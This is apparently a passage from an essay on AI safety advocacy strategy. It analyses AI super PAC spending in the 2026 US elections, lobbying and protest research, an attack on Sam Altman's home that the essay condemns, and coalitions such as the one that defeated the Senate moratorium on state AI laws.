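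### The New York primary

The two networks opposed each other directly in New York's 12th Congressional District. By Bores's account, the founders of Leading the Future said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him, and the group pledged at least $10 million to do it. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote.

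Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Lasher, promised on election night to pursue much the same AI agenda. He also told both groups of AI donors that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out. Another legislator considering an AI safety bill would have seen one sponsor of the RAISE Act lose and another win.

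It isn't clear that the advertisements caused Bores's loss, either. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Earlier in the race, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported two polls, one shared by each network. Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in a 2018 paper and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in general elections persuade almost nobody, on average. They found more persuasion in primaries, where voters can't simply choose by party. A crowded primary was therefore a good place for spending by AI groups to make a difference, but Public First spent nearly twice as much there as Leading the Future, and the candidate Public First backed lost.

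### Why the totals differ

News reports give very different figures for AI-related election spending, mostly because they count different things. Some include cryptocurrency groups, and others count spending only through the primaries. NOTUS reports the amount that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised in the second half of 2025, which is larger than any amount they spent.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
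|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together, whole election cycle | White |
| $125 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and affiliates in late 2025 | NOTUS |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests, whole cycle | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $43.3 million | AI super PACs in congressional races, up to the summer | WYSU |
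| $29 million | All AI and technology groups in the New York primary | WYSU |
| $27 million | AI groups in the New York primary, $19 million of it for Bores | Rogelberg |
| $21.3 million | The two networks in the New York primary | Sledge |

The larger totals are consistent. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. General election spending and money from other AI groups make up the difference between $50.7 million and $79 million.

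In New York, $8.1 million from Leading the Future and $15 million from Public First add up to about $23 million. You Can Push Back, a super PAC founded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, added $3.3 million for Bores, and smaller groups could account for the rest of the $27 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers the same two networks as the $23 million figure, so the difference probably comes from a different way of counting the filings.

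### What happened in November

AI groups largely avoided the contests that would decide control of Congress. A few days before the election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest outlay in a competitive race was between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

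Most Republicans whom either network had backed in close races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Republicans did badly almost everywhere that night, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). In NBC's exit polls, voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on that and nearly every other issue (Knox 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*). Rich donors also lost outside the AI contest, including two billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who were candidates themselves (Gioino 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*).

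Individual races offer a way to compare party and AI policy as explanations for the election results. The day after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed the competitive races that had been called. AI groups had spent money in nine of them.

| Race | What AI groups did | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future backed the Republican | Democrat |
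| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future backed the Republican in her primary, and a pro-regulation group later opposed her | Democrat |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First backed the Republican in his primary | Democrat |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First opposed the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed the Republicans | Democrats |
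| Nebraska Senate | Public First backed the Republican in his primary | Republican, over an independent |

Democrats won all eight races in which they had a candidate, whichever side the AI groups were on. Public First did well in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and badly in Alabama, where it had supported one. Knowing only the candidates' parties would have been enough to predict the winners of those eight races, though nine races are too few to rule out some effect of AI money.

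Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) sees a larger role for AI. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI "booster", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. Without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, this figure doesn't show whether a booster record hurt candidates. If that share was also around 87%, a booster record made no difference. A fairer test would compare boosters and sceptics from the same party in equally competitive districts to see whether the boosters had lost more support since their previous election.

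AI probably did help Democrats in a less direct way. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, far more than all the AI super PACs spent in total. Many of these advertisements were about electricity bills and tax breaks. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). However, a voter angry about a data centre raising her electricity bill might well have told a pollster that she voted on the cost of living.

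When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A new member of Congress can conclude that voters would like tougher rules, but that few will punish her for failing to pass any.

### Whether the attack on Bores raised AI's profile

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling The Intercept after his defeat that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A week before the vote, he had warned that a loss would send a chilling effect through every statehouse and congressional office. A candidate who has just lost has an obvious reason to find some good in the result. Kovacevich said "You only need to spin when you don't succeed", accusing advocates of AI regulation of spinning an embarrassing defeat, in a report carried by Encode AI.

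The attacks may well have raised Bores's profile. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First was also promoting him, with nearly twice as much money, and candidates often become better known as an election approaches. Nobody can separate the effect of the backlash against the attacks from that of $15 million in friendly advertising.

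Bores's claim about AI as an issue is harder to support. Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue it tracked, though it still ranked 29th out of 39. That rise was national, while the advertisements ran in part of Manhattan. People across the country were also hearing about data centres in their own towns, and AI executives were publicly predicting job losses. The primary did get national press coverage, so it may have increased interest in AI more among journalists and politicians than among voters.

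*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) explains well why attacking Bores was a mistake, even if the attack didn't transform public opinion. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, could frighten politicians because most voters paid no attention to cryptocurrency, so a politician gained nothing by standing up to the group. But more and more voters care about AI, and Bores could advertise that AI billionaires were attacking him. He called their spending "a credential".

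Some evidence suggests that other politicians weren't frightened. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his primary for the state senate. Bores wrote in June that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. By the autumn, the party and its allies were paying for the advertisements about data centres. Democrats evidently no longer considered AI a politically risky subject, although criticising a data centre is easier than proposing safety rules for the companies that use it.

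AI money can also hurt the candidates it supports. In a poll of likely voters in three states, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed. A group campaigning for tougher AI rules paid for the poll, presumably with Leading the Future in mind, but the finding could also apply to Public First, a network of AI super PACs that gets much of its backing from an AI company.

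### Pressure on the donors themselves

The super PAC Leading the Future lost one of its main sources of money without losing an argument about regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, had promised it $50 million and paid half. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he decided not to pay the rest at the end of September 2026, after an intense backlash. He told staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

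OpenAI's own employees seem to have been an important part of that backlash. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes the decision to them based on internal messages. AI companies depend on researchers who could easily find work at a competitor, so executives have good reason not to annoy them. The cancelled $25 million was almost a third of what all AI super PACs spent in the whole cycle. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

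Brockman may also have changed his mind about the substance, since by the end of November he and Altman were proposing limits on AI's capabilities. But the reason he gave his staff was cost, which is how pressure usually works. Advocates who want to influence AI companies may achieve more through the companies' employees than through another advertisement aimed at voters.

### Whether lobbying changes minds

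Companies spend heavily on lobbying between elections. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025. Political scientists have found that lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbying works mainly by helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. A legislator may sincerely support twenty causes but have time to work on only three. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and a count of likely votes makes one of those causes much easier to pursue, so the legislator does more for it without changing her opinion. If Hall and Deardorff are right, an AI safety group with a small budget should probably spend most of it on the few members who already care, because helping one of them with another amendment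 may achieve more than another meeting with an opponent.

Donations seem to be better at securing meetings than votes. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns, and told a randomly chosen group of the offices that the visitors were donors. Those offices were three to four times as likely to offer a meeting with a senior person, such as the member of Congress or the chief of staff. The experiment measured who turned up to the meeting, not what they did afterwards.

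The evidence that contributions change votes is weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that roughly three in four of the tests showed no significant effect on how legislators voted. However, voting records would not show whether a donor had persuaded a committee chair never to schedule a bill.

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Their findings suggest that money matters less than people think but that changing the law is hard for everyone. The richer side didn't win reliably. The side defending existing policy usually did, because it needed to block a change only once, while its opponents had to succeed at every stage. This works against people who want new AI laws, and it also worked against Leading the Future when it wanted Congress to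 override the states.

A lopsided count of meetings is evidence of unequal access but only weak evidence of unequal influence, because a technology minister would have to meet many technology companies even if he ignored everything they told him. In Segerie's count for Brussels, industry had most of the senior meetings on AI. British government departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, so researchers can compare companies with charities, unions and universities. However, the entries usually describe the subject in a few words, and a large round table can look much like a private conversation. The lists also leave out much of the contact between companies and officials.

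### The case for protest

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued for working outside institutions in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023). People who work on AI safety inside companies or government have to protect their access, so they tend to ask for things their colleagues might accept. Protesters have no such access to lose, so they can say that the companies should stop and that it is up to the companies to prove their systems safe. Elmore also thought the public was more receptive than many AI safety researchers assumed, and that each additional person could achieve a lot because so few were doing this work.

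She doesn't want everyone to leave their institutions. In her view, outside pressure makes inside work easier, because an official who proposes mandatory testing sounds moderate when protesters are demanding a halt. Insiders and protesters can help each other without coordinating.

Protesters can also put a specific question to one person. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The DeepMind protesters wanted Hassabis to say that his company would stop releasing more advanced models if the other AI companies did too. An executive who believes competition is forcing him to race should find that fairly easy to say, so a refusal would be informative.

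### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

The radical flank effect is social scientists' term for how a movement's most extreme members affect the rest of the movement. The effect can help the movement's moderate groups by making them look reasonable, or hurt them if the public doesn't distinguish them from the extreme members.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group increases support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group and a radical group in the animal rights or climate movement. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect. MIRI makes a radical demand by conventional means, so these experiments give no reason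 to think that its demand alone makes modest proposals more popular.

A study of real protests supports the same conclusion, though the effect was small. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no control group because the whole country heard about the protest, so other news that week may have contributed to the rise.

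Radical tactics often reduce support for the people who use them. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that people identified less with protesters who blocked roads or damaged property, and supported their cause less as a result. They called this the activist's dilemma because the same actions attract the most attention. Disruption could therefore help a moderate AI group while hurting the group responsible. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the public can tell the two groups apart, and most people have never heard of any AI safety organisation.

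### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the kind of AI development that Altman's company does, condemned the attack.

Violence against people who build AI is wrong because it is wrong to try to kill people. A firebomb also endangers families, neighbours and firefighters. The argument that saving billions of lives outweighs taking one depends on the attacker being right about the danger and right that the attack would reduce it. Other people just as sure of themselves could use the same argument to justify attacking AI safety researchers for delaying a cure for cancer. Societies leave force to courts and police because individuals are bad judges of when their own cause justifies it.

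An attack is also very unlikely to reduce the danger. OpenAI has other executives and thousands of employees, and its competitors would carry on if it closed tomorrow. Slowing AI requires rules that bind all these companies, which requires the cooperation of legislators, company staff and eventually foreign governments. Violence makes them all less willing to cooperate. An engineer with doubts about her employer is less likely to speak up if doing so associates her with someone who threw a firebomb at her boss's house.

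Research on past movements also gives little reason to expect violence to work. Omar Wasow studied American protests in the 1960s and found in 2020 that nonviolent protests by Black activists moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. He estimated that the violence probably tipped the 1968 presidential election to Richard Nixon. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns to overthrow governments or expel occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Both studies concern mass movements with very different aims from AI safety, so their figures don't apply directly to it, but a lone attacker has even less chance of gaining public support than an uprising does.

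Threats of violence have the same faults. They differ in kind from warning a congressman that he will lose an election over his vote, because voters are entitled to remove him but nobody is entitled to hurt him. A frightened official may also do the opposite of what the person threatening him wants, to avoid appearing to give in.

Advocates can reduce the risk of such attacks by saying clearly that violence is wrong and would fail, removing members who talk about committing it, and giving frightened people something useful to do. Some critics will say that anyone who calls AI companies a threat to every human life shares responsibility for the attacks. But stopping people from describing a danger they believe in would be a strange remedy, and it would apply equally to the company leaders who signed the 2023 statement.

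### Objections to using pressure

Rhetoric and money work equally well for either side, so advocates who use them may lose to richer opponents. The election results are more encouraging. By June, groups that wanted more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups that wanted fewer. But the safety groups could match the industry largely because part of the industry was funding them. Public First gets money from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. If Anthropic's commercial interests changed, Public First could be short of money when a costly law comes to a vote. Support from volunteers, employees and voters is harder to organise than a donation, but also harder to withdraw.

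Pressure can also turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as advertising did to some extent in 2026. Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. Newsweek found that Republicans and Democrats in Congress still held similar views on AI safety and regulation on average. They differed sharply only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on its five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. If voters come to see all AI rules as part of the argument over data centres, Republicans may start opposing rules they would otherwise accept.

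That would matter even with Democrats in control of Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Public First tries to avoid the problem by supporting candidates from both parties. This is sensible, but building a group of Republican allies is hard in a year when so many Republicans lose. Advocates can also choose Republican messengers, such as Fiefia, and spend money on primaries, where supporting one Republican over another doesn't help Democrats.

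Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its strategies tend to increase its own power even if nobody in it wants power for its own sake. It raises large sums of money, places people in government and tries to influence the leading companies. Outsiders can't inspect anyone's motives, and they have good reasons to resist any small group that gathers influence and says it is for everyone's benefit. Their resistance grows as the strategies become more effective.

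Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture in September was a hostile version of this. Lasher's victory speech was a milder version, and Manhattan Democrats liked it. A super PAC with money from an AI company's chief executive is a very bad way to reassure people who already suspect a power grab, even if its advertisements are all true.

A defender of pressure can reply that environmentalists, trade unions and churches all seek influence, and that refusing to seek it would leave AI policy to companies without such scruples. Ngo recommends that advocates care more about legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and supporting arrangements that stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He also recommends that they care more about being competent than about being in charge, but he doesn't ask them to give up influence altogether. An advocate could apply this by disclosing who funds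 her, publishing what she asks politicians for, and backing rules that would also limit the companies she likes. These habits limit her flexibility, but they make it much easier to answer a voter who asks what she really wants.

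## Coalitions with people who have other worries about AI

An advocate who has too few supporters to win a vote may still win by joining with people who have other worries about AI. Suppose a committee has 21 members. Five fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, four want to protect children from chatbots, three worry about fraud, and nine oppose any regulation. A bill that makes companies test their models for all three dangers before release gets 12 votes, one more than it needs, without anyone changing their mind about AI. A bill to ban superintelligence gets only five. A coalition can form quickly because its members only have to agree on the measure. But the seven members who worry about children or fraud will withdraw their votes if the measure stops serving their own purposes.

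### Open and covert alliances

In an open alliance, each group states its own reasons. The advocate can campaign for the testing bill alongside a children's charity and tell anyone who asks, including the charity, that her main worry is extinction. She may sincerely care about the charity's cause too, and she doesn't have to list every worry in every leaflet. The alliance becomes covert when she exaggerates a popular concern as cover for an aim she doesn't state, or hides her main reason from the people she works with.

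Advocates who are open about their aims may still be accused of hiding them. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses the advocacy group Humans First of being a fake grassroots movement built to infiltrate the right. Dossier is an openly partisan newsletter, and its accusation isn't evidence, but Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that such charges can do damage. He thinks senators took the opposition to a freeze on state AI laws seriously in 2025 because it looked genuine. If officials learn that AI safety donors set up a protest group, they may also dismiss people who would have protested anyway.

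Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people such as artists or workers. His model is Encode AI, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. He adds that a controversial movement does less damage to safety organisations if it doesn't look mainly like a safety group. Such a movement is honest if its members really hold the worries they present. If donors create it as cover for another aim, it is the kind of astroturfing he warns about.

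### The dispute over ControlAI's deepfake campaign

Before ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers about extinction risk, it campaigned for rules on deepfakes (AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people). In the comments on Alfour's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called that campaign misleading. He said its web page greatly exaggerated the problem, relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and tried to create a mood instead of making arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because he doubted that Alfour thought deepfakes were very bad and suspected that the real purpose was to slow AI down. He thought that if AI posed no risk of extinction, regulating it heavily because of deepfakes would obviously not be worthwhile.

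Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He quoted the page's claims that people use deepfakes for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse, and that anyone can make one from a single photo or ten seconds of someone's voice. He said these claims were arguments, written for the public rather than for LessWrong, and that a longer report set out the rest. He added that most people find pornography made without the subject's consent abhorrent. He asked Habryka how serious the campaign had made deepfakes seem, and how serious Habryka thought ControlAI believed they were. Alfour said the complaint would be understandable if the gap between the two was large. He also invited Habryka to send him the cost-benefit argument, which he said he had never seen.

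The exchange didn't settle either charge. Habryka didn't name a statistic that was wrong, and Alfour didn't defend the statistics. Alfour's essay says that ControlAI talked about extinction as well as other subjects during its early campaigns, so it wasn't keeping that worry secret. But he didn't say whether ControlAI would have campaigned on deepfakes without that worry, which is what Habryka doubted. An organisation in this position could avoid most of the argument by adding a sentence to its campaign page about its other reason.

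### The argument for a broader movement

A Transformer essay on why AI safety needs "normies", or ordinary people, describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office that drew a couple of hundred people at most. In the essay, Alex McCoy of Humans First says rich technologists' talk of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these worries symptoms of a few billionaires gathering enormous power that nobody can restrain. He argues that organisers should put the people AI has already hurt at the centre, because they will fight hardest.

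John Sherman, who campaigns mainly on extinction risk, calls nearer worries "side roads" to his destination. He wants advocates to approach people who are worried about their children or about data centres. The essay describes a hypothetical family in Ohio in which the father dislikes his employer's new AI policies, the teenager is always on ChatGPT, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. All of them have a reason to join a movement about AI, though perhaps none would join one about superintelligence. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly argues that concentrated power is common ground for people who worry about it for different reasons.

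Several of Transformer's readers objected to the strategy. One warned that it would tie the issue to the left while a Republican was in the White House, and thought advocates could reach conservatives in their own language. Another said the essay confused AI safety with AI governance, which is much broader. This reader considered unemployment caused by AI a real problem but not a safety problem, and saw no sense in putting "the most impacted" at the centre when the threat is to everyone. Other readers had tried to join the organisations from outside and found them insular. One said that people who don't share the belief in doom are made to feel crazy. These accounts support the essay's diagnosis, but they also suggest that recruiting ordinary people won't help much if they leave again.

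The reader who distinguished safety from governance is right that an AI escaping human control is a different problem from an AI taking someone's job. This weakens the essay's suggestion that people's present fears naturally lead to worry about extinction. It weakens the case for a coalition less, because partners can support the same policy for different reasons. Outside testing of new models could help with several worries at once, whereas retraining grants for people who lose their jobs would do nothing to prevent extinction.

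### Explaining superintelligence to conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and a conservative, had already tried to reach the right by appealing to its values. In September 2025, he told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence would ruin five things its members cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff.

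Miller began with extinction and explained that even the developers don't know how their systems work. Because many people find extinction too remote to worry about, he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said that AI companies would choose the values that AI tutors taught children, and that nobody would have a job, so every family would depend on welfare. He compared AI systems to immigrants who multiply without limit and never assimilate. He ended by asking for strict regulation, treaties and a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

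Miller stated his main worry and asked for the policy he wanted. One commenter on the published text asked whether he really opposed atheism and genetic engineering, saying it would be manipulative to pretend to share the audience's fear of them. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades, now considered himself an agnostic, and was fine with modest genetic selection. He objected to contempt for religion and to people who want machines to replace humanity. A nonbeliever can honestly tell believers that a company's plans conflict with their faith, but Miller could have mentioned his own position in the talk, where the audience would have heard it.

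Miller judged the talk successful because it led to good questions, long conversations and interest from conservative media. These show that people were listening, but not that they changed their minds. The approach can also make a wider coalition harder to build. Miller described the AI industry as the audience's political enemy and wanted people to treat developers of superintelligence as traitors. A progressive group or a trade union might support the same treaty but refuse to work with someone who compares AI to immigrants. The talk is on YouTube, so these groups can watch it too.

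### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried to use the federal budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws. States that kept enforcing them risked losing federal broadband money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* is a written example of an open alliance. These are six of the ten.

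| Who objected | Reason given |
|---|---|
| National Conference of State Legislatures | It would override the states and endanger children's privacy and safety |
| Institute for Family Studies | It would cancel state laws against pornographic deepfakes |
| Teamsters union | It would harm workers and their communities |
| Data & Society | It would stop states from regulating landlords' use of algorithms to set rents |
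| Encode AI | It would leave people exposed to deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud |
| Dario Amodei | AI is advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze with no federal plan |

None of the ten mentioned extinction. The wider opposition included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance of left-wing Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and populists such as Steve Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children from AI.

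Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The alliance nearly lost one of them, Senator Marsha Blackburn, when she agreed with Cruz on a version that would have lasted five years. It would also have exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Bannon and others protested to her office, and she withdrew from the deal. Blackburn said the new wording could still let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

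That margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Mowshowitz reports in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that, by one account, senators arranged a nearly unanimous vote to save face once they knew the moratorium would fail. He also found that the public opposition had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The vote probably reduced extinction risk a little anyway, because it left states free to enforce rules such as New York's RAISE Act on the most powerful models, but it created no new protection. Federal attempts to override state laws resumed in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and Congress was still considering the question a year later.

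Mowshowitz warns against treating this as a model for passing laws. Opponents can defeat a bad bill without agreeing on why it is bad. A good bill has to contain the right provisions, so its supporters need to say what those provisions are for. One commenter drew the opposite lesson, that advocates should fill their bill with things other people want and build a giant coalition. That might well get a bill passed, but the provisions on catastrophic risk would be the easiest to trade away if nobody had publicly defended them.

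### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The introduction listed worries ranging from lost jobs and lost freedom to extinction, so people could sign for different reasons without hiding them.

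The measure fits the danger much better than the Senate vote did, because it specifically targets the technology that could cause extinction. It also includes praise for AI tools short of superintelligence, which makes it hard to dismiss as general hostility to AI. But a statement isn't binding, and a former official risks very little by signing one.

Its demand did survive in a later, broader alliance. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI. The declaration repeats the call for a prohibition in almost the same words, and also demands an off-switch and independent oversight. However, visitors to one campaign page, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, sign a short pledge that doesn't mention superintelligence,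 although the longer text above it does, so a large number of signatures there would be weak evidence of support for a ban.

Bills to prohibit superintelligence followed in Washington and London in September 2026. That month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to build it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation needed practical solutions. Nobody can show that the 2025 statement caused any of this, especially since the Hugging Face incident happened in between. The statement gave politicians who want a ban some evidence that people on both the left and the right would publicly support one, but it hasn't measurably reduced extinction risk.

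### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit them in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and more than 70% of voters backed restrictions in towns such as Sunbury, Urbana and Granville (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Conserve Ohio, the campaign behind ten of the Ohio measures, is bipartisan.

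Voters' reasons for opposing data centres had little to do with superintelligence. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local power grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned about for years. Some of the opposition wasn't hostility to AI. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, and people who fear for their water supply might also object to a large factory.

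The measures were also all local, and some were only advisory, as Montminy (2026) points out in *Data Centers on the Ballot*. A company can build in another county instead. Many of the bans apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts. Much of what a company builds may also have nothing to do with advanced AI, since AI accounted for only about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*.

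Even a large effect on construction might not buy much time. Suppose the computing capacity available for AI doubles every year, and local bans permanently remove a tenth of it. Developers would then reach any given level of capacity later by

log₂(1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.15 years,

or about eight weeks. This assumes that nobody builds the missing tenth in Texas or abroad. The votes therefore did very little about extinction risk directly, and mostly showed that people don't want data centres near their homes.

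They may matter more through their effect on politicians. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey responded by saying technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A committee that began by investigating electricity bills could also ask the companies about safety, but only if one of its members wanted to know about it.

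### How coalitions break

Partners may settle for a law that solves only their own problem. The deal between Cruz and Blackburn was meant to let states protect children online, but Mowshowitz thought it would still have blocked any state law that mattered for catastrophic risk. Safety advocates had a chance to do the same to their partners a year later, in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill that combined twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development.

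Someone worried mainly about extinction might have accepted that exchange, but for a consumer group it meant losing existing protections. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. The partners stayed together, but the offer was too weak to test them much, and one with stricter audits would make the choice harder.

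In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects safety advocates to lose most of these bargains because nearly every other group in the coalition has more voters and a bigger lobby. He imagines a coalition that wants to pause AI and has the votes for a national moratorium, but not yet for the international treaty that would make it work. He thinks politicians facing an election would pass the moratorium and promise to deal with the treaty later.

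A coalition can also tie the issue to one party. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building data centres. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* warns that opponents will use it to portray all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism in the language of safety. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy with the sponsors' concerns, but Leicht notes that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the idea within hours. Support from the populist left and right falls short of 60 senators, and it may make the senators in between more nervous. The Ohio results suggest that voters are less divided over data centres than their representatives are, so the issue may not become partisan if Republicans also lead some of these campaigns.

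Finally, the measure a coalition agrees on may not address the danger, as Samin argued about laws against misuse. During a construction freeze, existing data centres would keep running, and companies could spend the money they would have spent on building on getting more out of them. Leicht adds that if only the United States stopped, investors and researchers would eventually start again somewhere else, perhaps in a country where voters have no say. He therefore thinks a partial pause would be worse than none.

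*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that an anti-AI movement is forming whatever safety advocates do, so they should join it and try to steer it. Leicht answered in the comments that he also expects the movement to form, but he doubts that safety advocates can steer it far enough to get an international pause and fears they will damage their own cause by trying. Another commenter pointed out that Sanders's data centre bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws protecting humanity from existential risks.

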